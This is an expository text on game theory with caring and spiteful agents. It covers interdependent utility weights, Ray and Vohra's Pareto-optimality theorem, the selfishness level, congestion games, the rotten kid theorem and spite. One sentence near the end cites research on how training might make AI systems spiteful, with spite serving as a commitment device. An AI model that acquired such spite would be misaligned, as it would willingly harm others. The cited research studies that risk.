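The numbers h allow for utilities in different units. If a = 2 and b = 0.25, Ann's weight is above one, but the condition still holds with h = 3 for Ann and h = 1 for Ben, because 3 > 2 × 1 and 1 > 0.25 × 3. For two agents, the condition is equivalent to |ab| < 1.

Bergstrom extended the theory to infinite sequences of agents to model generations that care about their descendants. If each generation puts a weight of 0.5 on the utility of the next, it puts 0.25 on its grandchildren's payoff and 0.125 on its great-grandchildren's, so the weight works like a discount factor.

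Now take three agents who each put 0.4 on the utility of each of the others. Adding their three equations gives

total utility = total payoff + 0.8 × total utility

so total utility is five times total payoff. Putting this back into agent 1's equation gives

u1 = (3 × x1 + 2 × x2 + 2 × x3)/1.4

A weight of 0.4 on each of the others' utilities is therefore the same as r = 2/3 on each of their payoffs. Agent 1 cares about agent 2 directly, and also because agent 3, whom it cares about, cares about agent 2.

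If the three agents raise their weights to 0.5, the sum becomes total utility = total payoff + total utility. The equations then have no solution unless the payoffs add up to zero, in which case they have infinitely many.

With n agents who all put the same weight w on each other's utility, the equivalent weight on payoffs is

r = w/(1 − (n − 2) × w)

In a group of ten, a weight of w = 0.1 on each other's utility is equivalent to a weight of r = 0.5 on each other's payoffs, and w has to stay below 1/9. Negative weights shrink when converted to weights on payoffs. If three agents put −0.4 on each other's utility, r is only −0.29, because agent 2's gains lower agent 3's utility, which raises agent 1's. With more than two agents, a modeller who estimates a weight on utilities and uses it as a weight on payoffs will therefore understate mutual affection and overstate mutual dislike.

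Simon and colleagues simplify large groups by treating the group itself as an extra agent. Members care about the group's success but not directly about one another, and the group's success depends partly on how happy they are. Their example is a volunteer group choosing its next activity. The modeller multiplies each member's weight on the group by the group's weight on that member, then adds up the products. Simon and colleagues require only that this sum not equal one, but the answer makes sense only if the sum is below one. With ten members who each put a weight of 0.5 on the group, the group's weight on each member must be below 0.2. The model suits people loyal to a cause better than it suits a family, where one person may care about a sister but not a cousin.

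### No solution, several solutions, or an absurd one

*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects examples of how interdependent utilities can fail. Suppose each of two agents has a utility equal to the other's plus 1. Each would have to be happier than the other, so no pair of utilities satisfies both conditions.

If each agent's utility is instead the square root of the other's, there are two solutions, one where both utilities are 0 and one where both are 1. Ray and Vohra interpret this as two people who love each other and could be happy together or unhappy together. This is plausible for a couple, but a modeller who needs one utility for each outcome also needs a rule for choosing between the solutions.

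Their last example, which comes from the economist David Pearce, is more dangerous because it has exactly one solution. Each agent puts a weight of 2 on the other's utility:

u1 = x1 + 2 × u2 and u2 = x2 + 2 × u1

The formula gives u1 = −(x1 + 2 × x2)/3. These agents like their own payoffs and are very fond of each other, yet a higher payoff for either lowers the utility of both. Pearce pointed out that no plausible process of adjustment leads to this solution. If x1 falls by 1, u1 should fall by 1, then u2 by 2, then u1 by a further 4, and so on without end. In Jamison's version, both payoffs are 1. Repeated updating raises each utility from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit, while solving the equations gives −1 for each. Jamison therefore defines utilities as the limit of updating, so this system has none.

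A computer will solve Pearce's equations without reporting an error, even when the solution makes no sense. In the maze with the boulder, suppose Large and Small each put a weight of 2 on the other's utility. The formula gives Large −3.67 for clearing the path, −2.67 for leaving the boulder and 0.33 for blocking the path. Blocking has the highest value, so Large shuts Small out even though it cares strongly about Small's utility.

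Simon and colleagues find that interdependent preferences have a solution in most cases, but their basic condition for two agents with linear utilities requires only that ab is not 1, so Pearce's example, where ab = 4, satisfies it. They add that requiring ab to be at most 1 would rule out such cases, and that weights adding up to one always meet this requirement.

Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it avoids all three failures. For any fixed actions, it must have exactly one solution and be bounded, meaning that if the agents start from extremely high or low utilities, one round of updating reduces the largest absolute value among them. They also require subcoherence, which means that every smaller group must be coherent when the modeller holds everyone else's utility fixed.

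### Why equilibria can be Pareto optimal

Ray and Vohra's main result concerns games in which each agent's utility depends only on its own action and the others' utilities. (They call utility "payoff".) For example, Ben's evening at the opera affects Ann only by changing how happy he is. If such a game is coherent and subcoherent, and each utility changes continuously with the others, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, measured in utilities.

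The theorem holds whether the agents love each other, hate each other, or do some of both. This is surprising because games in which agents affect each other usually have inefficient equilibria.

The linear case shows why the sign of the weights doesn't matter. Suppose the absolute weights in each agent's row add up to at most 0.8. An agent's own payoff depends only on its own action, and a higher payoff raises its utility after all the feedback is counted, so in equilibrium every agent has chosen the action with the highest payoff. Now suppose some other outcome would raise at least one agent's utility and lower nobody's. If the agent whose utility rises most gains 3, the others' gains can account for at most 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 of that. At least 0.6 would have to come from the agent's own payoff, which is already as high as it can be, so no such outcome exists. If the agent hates some of the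 others, their gains reduce its utility, and even more of the increase would have to come from its own payoff.

Ray and Vohra illustrate hate with two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy, who each enjoy whiskey and can drink at most 1 unit. If each puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's utility, both drink the full unit and get a utility of 0.67. Hatfield would be happier if McCoy abstained, but McCoy would be worse off, and if both abstained, both would get 0. Ray and Vohra's version uses weights of −2. Each man's utility then works out to (2 × the other's whiskey − his own whiskey)/3. Drinking lowers a man's own utility, so both abstain and get 0, although they would each get 0.33 if both drank. With these weights, the system has a unique solution but isn't bounded, and the theorem fails.

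Pareto optimality narrows down the possible outcomes less for enemies than for friends. When nobody's utility falls as another's rises, one set of utilities is the best available for everybody, and every equilibrium reaches it. When agents hate each other, there are usually many Pareto-optimal outcomes, including the one in which only Hatfield drinks.

### The general proof and the prisoner's dilemma

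The theorem also holds when utilities aren't linear, but the proof is longer. Ray and Vohra call a change of action naively profitable if it would benefit an agent if everybody else's utility stayed the same. They show that in a coherent system, a change is profitable after all the feedback if and only if it is naively profitable. At an equilibrium, therefore, no agent has a naively profitable change.

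Suppose that two agents are at an equilibrium and that another pair of actions would be better for both. With those new actions fixed, one curve shows agent 1's utility at each level of agent 2's, and another shows agent 2's utility at each level of agent 1's. The curves cross at the better outcome. If agent 2's utility stayed at its equilibrium level, agent 1's new action would give agent 1 no more utility than it had in equilibrium, since otherwise switching to that action would have been naively profitable. The same holds with the agents swapped. Boundedness and continuity then force the curves to cross again, so the new actions would have two solutions for the agents' utilities, which contradicts coherence.

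With three or more agents, the second crossing may not exist. Ray and Vohra instead fix some agents' utilities and remove those agents from the game. They show that if the original game had an inefficient equilibrium of this kind, the same contradiction would have to appear in a smaller game. They repeat this until one agent is left, whose utility depends only on its own action, so the contradiction can't occur. This step of the proof requires subcoherence, and they construct a three-agent game that is coherent but not subcoherent and has an inefficient equilibrium.

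The prisoner's dilemma has an inefficient equilibrium, so it must break one of the conditions. Each player's payoff depends on the other's action, not on the other's utility. The game can still be put into the required form by treating the payoffs in the earlier table as if they depended on a player's own action and the other's utility. A cooperator then gets 3 if the other's utility is 3 and 0 if it is 5. A defector gets 5 if the other's utility is 0 and 1 if it is 1.

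If this version were coherent and continuous, a cooperator facing someone with a utility of 1 could get at most 1, because otherwise moving away from mutual defection would be naively profitable. Because the cooperator's utility is bounded, it is higher than the other's when the other's is extremely low. By continuity, the two utilities must then be equal at some value at or below 1. That value is a second solution for mutual cooperation, alongside 3 each, so the system can't be coherent.

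Ray and Vohra show that a similar prisoner's dilemma can be coherent if one player's utility can jump as the other's changes, though it is hard to think of a feeling that works like their example. In it, a defector's utility falls to 0 as the other player's rises to 3, then jumps to 3 as soon as the other's goes any higher.

Adding affection to a prisoner's dilemma doesn't bring it under the theorem either, because each player's action still changes the other's payoff directly. If the two players put a weight of 0.2 on each other's utility, the equations are coherent, and mutual defection gives each player 1.2/0.96 = 1.25. A player who switched to cooperation alone would get 1/0.96 = 1.04, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.75. Ray and Vohra don't suggest that games of love and hate are common. *No-harm principle, rationality,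 and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) reaches Pareto-optimal equilibria differently, by having players maximise their utility subject to a rule against harming others.

### Later extensions

Solving the equations can imply that agents know more than they do. Suppose Ben puts a weight of 0.5 on Ann's utility, and Ann and her friend Carl put the same weight on each other's. The solution gives Ben a weight of 0.67 on Ann's payoff and 0.33 on Carl's, even if Ben has never heard of Carl. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, use this kind of example to argue for a simpler equilibrium, in which each agent chooses its best action given how happy the others seem to be, and the others are in fact that happy. Ben can then respond to Ann's happiness without knowing what causes it.

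Heifetz and colleagues prove that these equilibria are also Pareto optimal under a condition they call non-reinforcing mutual affection. The condition requires that whenever all the agents' beliefs about each other's utility shift, at least one agent's actual utility doesn't move far enough to match. For two agents with linear utilities, this means ab < 1, where a and b are the weights they put on each other's utility. Both weights can therefore be large if they have opposite signs. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 3 on Ben's utility and Ben puts −0.5 on hers. With payoffs of 4 and 2, their equilibrium utilities are 4 and 0, and the theorem applies. But if they start from their payoffs and repeatedly update, Ann's utility goes to 10, then 4, then −5, and the swings keep widening. An equilibrium can therefore be Pareto optimal even when a small error about someone's utility would grow without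 limit.

Their proof requires smooth utilities, which Ray and Vohra's does not, but it doesn't require a solution for every possible set of actions. In a nonlinear model, keeping every weight below 1 doesn't guarantee a solution. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which each agent's weight on the other is always below 1 but approaches 1 as utilities rise. For one pair of actions there is no solution, because both utilities would have to be infinite.

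They also explain why earlier economists had found inefficiency even among people who love each other. In those models, people affected one another through the rules of the game or by drawing on a shared resource. Suppose Ann has 0.8 of a cake and Ben has 0.2, each values their own share by its logarithm, and neither can give any away. If each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other, moving some cake from Ann to Ben makes both happier. Ann gains from the transfer whenever her weight on Ben is above 0.25. The theorem doesn't apply here because one person's share limits the other's.

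Princepe and colleagues let the weights change. Each person gradually adjusts how much they care about each neighbour in whatever direction makes them happier, but caring either way reduces their enjoyment of their own payoff. In their model the well-off tend to become selfish, and spite, which is directed at the worst off, can appear only when someone's baseline happiness is negative. These results depend heavily on where the happiness scale has its zero, because a negative weight on another person's negative happiness adds to one's own. Moving the zero can therefore turn a spiteful person into a kind one. In the linear model with fixed weights, the zero makes no difference.

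Dziewulski and Woźny work with rankings and model an altruist as a rule that turns the other person's ranking of the options into the altruist's own. They show that someone is an altruist in this sense exactly when that person follows the other's ranking wherever it agrees with the one he or she would have had alone. Their theory doesn't extend Ray and Vohra's theorem, because they leave two-sided concern for future research. Two of their examples suggest that the two-sided case will be hard even with rankings, because it can have too many solutions or no useful one. A conformist adopts the other's ranking, so two conformists could share any ranking. A contrarian reverses the other's ranking, so a conformist paired with a contrarian can be consistent only if both are indifferent between all the options.

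### Checks before using such a model

1. Decide whether the loop is needed. For two agents with linear utilities and fixed weights, a weight r on the other's payoff predicts the same choices and is easier to use. With three or more agents, the two kinds of weight have different values.

2. Keep each agent's own utility out of its own formula. Jamison warns against making Ann's utility an average of her own utility and Ben's. Her utility would then have to equal his, however good or bad her dinner was.

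3. Add up the absolute weights in each row of A. If every total is below 1, a linear system has one stable solution. If some total is higher, the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value settles the matter, since updating converges from any starting point only if it is below 1. In a nonlinear model the row totals should stay below some fixed number less than 1, such as 0.9, at every level of utility.

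4. Raise each agent's payoff by 1 and solve again. The agent's own utility should rise, and if all the weights are positive, nobody's should fall. Pearce's example fails this test at once.

5. Check the units. In a loop, a change of units affects the weights in both directions. If the modeller records Ben's utility in units a tenth of the size, Ann's weight on it has to be divided by 10 and Ben's weight on hers multiplied by 10.

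6. Before relying on Ray and Vohra's theorem, list every way in which one agent's action reaches another. If an action changes someone else's payoff directly, or uses up something they share, the equilibrium may be inefficient however fond of each other the agents are.

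## Solving games between agents who care about each other

A modeller can solve a game between agents who care about each other by representing each agent's concern for the others as a weight r on their payoffs, then turning the game into an ordinary one.

1. Write down what each agent gets for itself in every cell of the table.
2. To each agent's payoff in each cell, add r times the other agent's payoff (with more than two agents, r times the sum of the others' payoffs). The result is the agent's utility.
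3. Find the Nash equilibria of the new table.
4. Read those equilibria back in the original payoffs to see how the agents fare.

The last step matters because a higher r raises an agent's utility wherever the other agent's payoff is positive, even if nobody's behaviour changes. If two agents each get a payoff of 3, each has a utility of 3 at r = 0 and 6 at r = 1, but their payoffs are the same. The same steps work if the agents' weights differ or are negative.

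### The prisoner's dilemma

With the payoffs from the first section (5, 3, 1 and 0), a player with weight r has these utilities:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 + 3r | 5r |
| You defect | 5 | 1 + r |

Against a defector, cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, so it is worth doing if r is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, it lowers yours by 2 and raises theirs by 3, so r has to be above 2/3.

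| Both players' r | Equilibria (without randomising) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect, which is dominant | 1 and 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates and the other defects, either way round | 0 and 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate, which is dominant | 3 and 3 |

In the middle range, each player cares enough to cooperate with a defector but would still defect against a cooperator. Both would rather be the defector (at r = 0.5, the defector's utility is 5 and the cooperator's is 2.5), and the model does not determine which of them will defect.

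If the players' weights differ, the more caring one can be exploited. A player with r = 0.5 who meets a selfish player cooperates and gets 0, whereas with r = 0.2 the same player would have defected and got 1. A player with r = 0.7 also gets 0 against an opponent with r = 0.5, because the first player always cooperates and the opponent responds by defecting. The total payoff in both cases is 5, compared with 2 under mutual defection, but the defector gets all of it.

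People sometimes cooperate with a known defector. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment by Batson and Ahmad in which participants learned that the other player had already defected. The experimenters had led some participants to feel empathy for that player, who had just been through a painful break-up. 45% of these participants cooperated, compared with nobody in the control group. The cooperators can't have been trying to influence the other player's choice, since it was already fixed.

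Colman and colleagues also study players who care only about the other's payoff, which is an angle of 90° in social value orientation. Such players reach a Berge equilibrium, in which no player would get a higher payoff if the others changed their choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual cooperation.

Some prisoner's dilemmas have no middle range in which one player exploits the other. If mutual defection paid 2 each instead of 1, cooperating with a defector would cost 2 and give the other player 3 more, so both thresholds would be 2/3. If mutual defection paid 2.5 each, the threshold against a defector would rise to 1. Between 2/3 and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would then both be equilibria, so players who cared a lot about each other could still both defect. For the farmers Anil and Bala, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperating always costs 1 and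 gives the other farmer 2 more. Both thresholds are therefore 1/2, the ratio of cost to benefit, as in Hamilton's rule.

### How much concern a game needs

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) turn the upper threshold into a measure that applies to any game. They add α times all players' total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium.

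In the original prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 6, from mutual cooperation. A player who defects from it gains 2 and reduces the total by 1. The player will stay if α × 1 is at least 2, so the selfishness level is 2. To convert this to a welfare weight, note that α times the total includes α times the player's own payoff. Utility is therefore (1 + α) × own + α × other, and

r = α/(1 + α) = 2/3

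Apt and Schäfer define the appeal factor of a deviation as the player's private gain divided by the loss in total payoff. To find the selfishness level of a finite game, the modeller takes an outcome with the highest total and finds the largest appeal factor among deviations from it, which is the α that outcome needs. If several outcomes tie for the highest total, the modeller excludes any from which a player could gain by moving alone to another of them, then uses the smallest α needed by those that remain.

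A more common measure in computer science is the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Here it is 6/2 = 3. If mutual defection gave each player 2, the price of anarchy would fall to 1.5, but the selfishness level would still be 2, because the payoff from mutual defection doesn't affect whether a player leaves mutual cooperation. For the same reason, the selfishness level doesn't show whether mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The level is still 2 when mutual defection gives each player 2.5, even though mutual defection then remains an equilibrium until r reaches 1.

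In a public goods game, players contribute money to a pot, which the organiser doubles and shares equally among them. The selfishness level of this game rises with the size of the group. In a group of four, someone who puts in £1 gets 50p back and gives the other three £1.50 between them. Contributing costs the player 50p, so they need an r of at least 1/3 to be willing to do it, which corresponds to a selfishness level of 0.5. In a group of 100, the contributor gets back only 2p and the others receive £1.98, so r has to be about 0.49. If the organiser multiplied the pot by more than two, a lower r would be enough. Apt and Schäfer point out that experimenters have seen more free riding in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

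Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including Cournot competition, where firms selling the same good each choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. Their joint profit is highest, at 36, when each produces 3. A firm that produces an extra 0.1 gains 0.29 and reduces the joint profit by only 0.01, so the appeal factor is 29. The factor is 299 for an extra 0.01 and grows without limit as the deviation shrinks, so no finite α removes the incentive to deviate.

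When each firm puts weight r on the other's profit, it produces 12/(3 + r), and its own profit rises from 16 at r = 0 to 17.6 at r = 0.5 and 18 at r = 1. A weight of 0.5 therefore gets the firms about four-fifths of the possible gain, though only r = 1 gets them all of it. Because the firms care about each other but not about their customers, their altruism works like a cartel and harms customers by raising the price from 4 at r = 0 to 6 at r = 1.

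### How altruism can lower everyone's payoff

Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, showed that altruism can create coordination problems where selfish agents would have none. Suppose two students are deciding whether to study for an exam, with these payoffs:

| | The other studies | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You study | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 2 for you, −4 for the other |
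| You don't | −4 for you, 2 for the other | 0 for you, 0 for the other |

Selfish students both study, because studying is dominant. If they care about each other, there can be a second equilibrium in which neither studies, out of consideration for the other. When neither is studying, a student who starts gains 2 but lowers the other's payoff by 4, so starting isn't worthwhile if r, the weight each places on the other's payoff, is at least 1/2. Both students get 0 in this equilibrium, compared with 2 each if both study.

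At every r, it is still an equilibrium for both students to study, and both prefer this equilibrium, so a short conversation should be enough for them to reach it. Neither needs to be confident in the other, since at r = 1 a student does better by studying as long as the chance that the other will study is above 1/4. Altruism creates a coordination problem for these students, but there is little reason to expect them to fail to solve it.

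Corts also shows that when agents care about each other but put more weight on themselves, total welfare can fall even without a coordination problem. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a parent decides whether to help a grown-up child, and the child decides whether to work. The parent's payoff comes first.

| | Child works | Child idles |
|---|---|---|
| Parent refuses | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
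| Parent helps | −1, 13 | −8, 17 |

If both are selfish, the parent refuses to help, the child works, and the total is 10. If both have r = 0.5, the parent helps whatever the child does, so the child can count on the help. Idling then raises the child's own payoff by 4 and lowers the parent's by 7, which the child counts as only 3.5, so the child idles. In this equilibrium, the only one, the parent gets −8 and the child 17, for a total of 9, which is less than if both were selfish. At r = 0.6, the child would work and the total would rise to 12.

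Neither example contradicts Ray and Vohra's theorem about Pareto-optimal equilibria, which doesn't cover games where one agent's action directly changes another's payoff.

### Stable and unstable equilibria

Milchtaich found a general condition for whether more concern helps or hurts the players, based on the stability of the equilibrium. He considers symmetric games in which all the players have the same r, and the equilibrium moves gradually as r gradually rises. If the equilibrium is stable, the players' payoffs rise or stay the same. If it is definitely unstable and moves at all, their payoffs fall.

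Under one definition, an equilibrium strategy is stable if players who switch one by one to any nearby strategy lose utility on average by switching. It is "definitely unstable" if they gain on average.

His main example is a duopoly with no production costs, in which the price depends on total output Q:

price = [(Q + 0.4) × ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2)

With this unusual demand curve, a firm's best response to higher output from its competitor is to produce more itself, and for r near 0 there are two symmetric equilibria. Solving for them at r = 0 and r = 0.01 gives these figures for each firm:

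| | Output at r = 0 | Profit at r = 0 | Output at r = 0.01 | Profit at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-output equilibrium | 1.25 | 0.159 | 1.06 | 0.187 |
| High-output equilibrium | 3.89 | 0.050 | 5.19 | 0.038 |

A higher r makes each firm produce less for any given output of the other. Near the low-output equilibrium, a firm responds to a small cut by its competitor with a smaller cut, so the cuts die out and the firms settle at a slightly lower output. Near the high-output equilibrium, it responds with a larger cut, so the two firms' choices are consistent again only at a higher output.

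Firms at 3.89 that came to care slightly more about each other would probably not move up to 5.19. If each kept responding to the other's last choice, they would keep cutting output until they reached the low-output equilibrium, where profits are much higher. That makes the harmful case less worrying in practice. Milchtaich's definition of stability concerns only incentives, not how players adjust over time, but he also shows that altruism can make everyone worse off even at equilibria that are stable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which more successful strategies spread.

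The two tables above also fit his theorem if the players can randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma with r between 1/4 and 2/3, there is a third equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r). It is stable because defecting becomes more attractive as the others cooperate more. As r rises through this range, the average payoff rises from 1 to 3, passing 2.56 at r = 0.5. In the exam game with r above 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which each student studies with probability (2r − 1)/(2 + 2r). It is unstable because studying becomes more attractive as the others study more. Its average payoff falls from 0 at r = 1/2 to −0.25 at r = 1.

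The theorem can't rule out a jump from one equilibrium to another. When r is above 1/2, it is stable for both students to study and also for neither to study. If neither is studying, neither has a reason to start alone.

### Altruism in traffic

Congestion games model people who share roads, machines or other resources that get slower as more people use them. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes and another takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower than the first, and everyone spends 60 minutes. The average time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when half the drivers take each road.

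No single driver has a noticeable effect on the traffic, so the modeller has each one count the rate at which extra cars delay the others. At r = 0.5, two-thirds of the drivers take the second road and the average travel time is 46.7 minutes. A toll equal to the delay each driver causes would have the same effect. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that if drivers are responding to such a toll, r is the rate at which a driver converts money into time.

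When agents minimise costs, the price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, showed that if every driver puts a weight of at least r on other drivers' delays, the price of anarchy is at most 1/r. When delays are linear in traffic, Chen and colleagues give the tighter bound of 4/(3 + 2r − r²).

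When each user is big enough to affect the others, the worst-case equilibrium gets worse as r rises. For linear delays, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4r)/(2 + r). Chen and colleagues credit this result to *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010). The total delay in the best equilibrium, however, is at most 2/(1 + r) times the optimum.

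| r | Negligible users: bound on the worst equilibrium | Sizeable users: worst equilibrium | Sizeable users: bound on the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 2.8 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last column gives only an upper limit. For selfish users the exact figure is 1.58, according to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013).

The gap between the best and worst cases widens because altruists are reluctant to disturb other people. Chen and colleagues explain that they accept more situations as they are, both good and bad. *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) gives an example with two players and four resources. Each player can use the first resource alone or any two of the other three. The lowest total cost is 15, and every equilibrium achieves it when r is below 0.75. When r is 0.75 or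 higher, there is also an equilibrium with a total cost of 16, in which one player uses the first resource at a cost of 10 and the other uses the third and fourth at a cost of 6. The first player could save 1.5 by switching to the second and third, but this would raise the other player's cost by 2, so a player with r of at least 0.75 has no reason to switch. Both players would have to move to reach the lowest total cost.

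The price of anarchy describes the worst game in a family, and the worst game at r = 0.5 may not be the worst at r = 0. Milchtaich therefore warns that the increase in the bound from 2.5 to 3 doesn't mean that users of any particular network would lose by caring more. He proves that users can't lose if two conditions hold. The amount one more user adds to the total cost must never fall as use rises. It must also be possible to get from any pattern of use to any other by moving one player at a time, without the load on any resource overshooting its final level. When each user's effect on the others is negligible, more concern never raises the total cost as long as everyone has the same r.

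*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies traffic in which some drivers are completely altruistic and the rest completely selfish. In the worst case, the mixture produces more congestion than if everyone were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruists' share approaches zero or one.

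An invented example shows how this can happen. Half the drivers can choose between a bridge and a back road that always takes 90 minutes. The other half can choose between the same bridge and a ring road that always takes 60 minutes. The bridge's travel time is proportional to its traffic, and is 60 minutes when half of all the drivers use it. If everyone is selfish, the first group takes the bridge, the second takes the ring road, and everyone spends 60 minutes.

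If the first group becomes altruistic, with r = 1, each of its drivers reckons that using the bridge takes 60 minutes of their own time and 60 minutes of other people's, so they take the back road. Selfish drivers from the ring road then fill the bridge until it takes 60 minutes again. The altruists now spend 90 minutes, the selfish drivers still spend 60, and the average rises to 75. If the second group became altruistic too, the average would fall to about 58. The altruists go wrong because they count the delay they cause on the bridge without allowing for the selfish drivers who will take their place.

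The road layout can also affect whether altruism makes congestion worse. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) cites an earlier result that altruists can't worsen congestion if delays are linear and the network is made of sections joined end to end, where each route through a section includes a stretch of road that no other route through that section uses.

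### The rotten kid theorem

In the traffic example, selfish drivers undid the altruists' good work. By contrast, under Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem (1974), even selfish members of a family will act to maximise its total income if a caring head of the household gives money to all the other members.

Suppose a parent earns 100 and a selfish daughter earns 20, and the parent likes to leave her with a third of the family's total income, as a parent who maximises ln(own consumption) + 0.5 × ln(hers) would. The total is 120, so the parent gives her 20 and she ends up with 40. If she does something that costs her 5 and earns the parent 11, the total rises to 126 and she ends up with 42. If she does something that earns her 5 and costs the parent 8, the total falls to 117 and she ends up with 39. She therefore does the first and not the second, even though she doesn't care about the parent.

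Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism* that the parent doesn't need to know who caused a change in the family's income. The gift would adjust in the same way if the income had changed by luck, although the adjustment may look like a reward or punishment for the child.

*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) sets out assumptions under which the argument works. The children must act first, and the parent must divide the money afterwards. If the parent had fixed the allowance at 20 in advance, the daughter would have kept the whole gain of 5 and ignored the parent's loss of 8. Each person's consumption must also rise with the family's income, as the daughter's third does. Finally, the parent must be rich enough to give something to every child whatever happens. If the parent and the daughter earned 60 each, the daughter would already have more than a third, so the parent would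 give her nothing and she would have no reason to sacrifice for the family.

The most demanding assumption is that the children care only about money, or about things that convert into money in a particular way. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, showed that the theorem can fail without what economists call transferable utility. In the most general version that works, each child's utility is

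A × own consumption + B

where A and B can depend on what everyone in the family does, and B can differ between children but A can't. In Friedman's example, a boy would enjoy kicking his little sister. If the kick is worth less to him than it costs her, both measured in money, he will refrain, because the parent's gifts will adjust and leave him worse off. This requires that the money value of the kick doesn't depend on how much money each child has.

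Free time can break the condition, because it often makes money more enjoyable. Suppose a parent earns 66 and a daughter can earn 54 by working. Her utility is her consumption if she works and twice her consumption if she doesn't, and the parent maximises √(own consumption) + √(her utility). If she works, the family has 120 and the parent splits it equally, so her utility is 60. If she idles, the family has only 66, but each pound she spends adds twice as much to her utility, so the parent gives her two-thirds of it. She then has 44 to spend and a utility of 88, so she is better off idling. The parent is left with 22 instead of 60 and has a lower utility, even counting the daughter's gain.

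Bergstrom notes that economists have also found the theorem to fail when people can choose between spending now and later, and when a family faces an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to move house or have a child. These situations are common in family life, and he concludes that the theorem fails under even slightly more realistic assumptions. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) shows that part of the theorem still holds when children can influence the trade-off between their own utility and the parent's. They still act in the parent's interest if the parent treats the children's utilities as substitutes, shifting support away from a child whose happiness becomes more expensive to provide.

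## Solving games when agents want each other to lose

The steps for solving a game between altruists also work when agents want each other to do badly. The modeller only has to make the welfare weight negative. With s for the strength of spite (s = −r),

utility = own payoff − s × the other's payoff

### From mild rivalry to zero-sum games

An agent with s = 0.1 will give up one unit of its own payoff only if the other agent loses at least 10 as a result. At s = 1, or r = −1, only the difference between the two payoffs matters, so the other agent need only lose 1. Above s = 1, the agent will accept a bigger loss than it inflicts.

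If both players in a two-player game have s = 1, their utilities add up to zero in every outcome. The game is then zero-sum, and one player can gain only if the other loses. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation gives each player a utility of 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual defection gives each 1 − 1 = 0. Both players are indifferent between these two outcomes, so they would gain nothing from a binding agreement to cooperate.

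Two players' interests are exactly opposed whenever their strengths of spite, s, multiply to 1, even if the values differ, as 0.5 and 2 do. If the product is below 1, some changes that raise both payoffs also raise both utilities. If it is above 1, a change can raise both utilities only if it lowers both payoffs. For example, two players with s = 2 would rather get 1 each than 3 each. In larger groups, it takes less spite to make a game zero-sum. With n players who all have the same s towards each of the others, the threshold is 1/(n − 1), or 0.5 for three players.

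Papers on spite use two scales. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) uses a weight α equal to s. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2007) and *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions* divide a total weight of 1 between the agent's own profit and its competitors' losses. On the second scale, if α is the weight on the losses, s = α/(1 − α). An agent with α = 1 is "completely malicious" and cares only about harming others.

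Spite between competitors can be good for everyone else. The two firms in the earlier example have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. With spite of strength s, each produces 12/(3 − s). Each firm's profit falls from 16 at s = 0 to 11.5 at s = 0.5 and to zero at s = 1, when the price is zero and the firms sell at cost. Altruism, by contrast, made these firms act like a cartel.

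A firm can also profit from being the only spiteful one. If one firm has s = 1, its selfish competitor knows that it will produce 6, and so cuts its own output to 3. The spiteful firm then earns 18, more than the 16 it would earn if both were selfish, and the competitor earns 9. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call this use of spite a commitment device, and list it among the reasons why training might produce spiteful AI systems.

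### Telling spite from envy, punishment and competition

An agent that pays to harm another may have any of four motives. They lead to different behaviour once the circumstances change.

| Motive | What the agent wants | What would stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Spite | The other's loss, for its own sake | A high enough price |
| Envy | Not to be behind | Putting the agent ahead |
| Punishment | To change how the other behaves later | A target that has done nothing wrong, or can't respond |
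| Competition | A higher payoff for itself later | Ending the competition |

The last two are instrumental, so they belong in the agent's own payoff, not in s. To isolate spite, an experimenter needs an anonymous, one-off and costly decision about someone who has done nothing to the decider, has less than the decider and can't retaliate.

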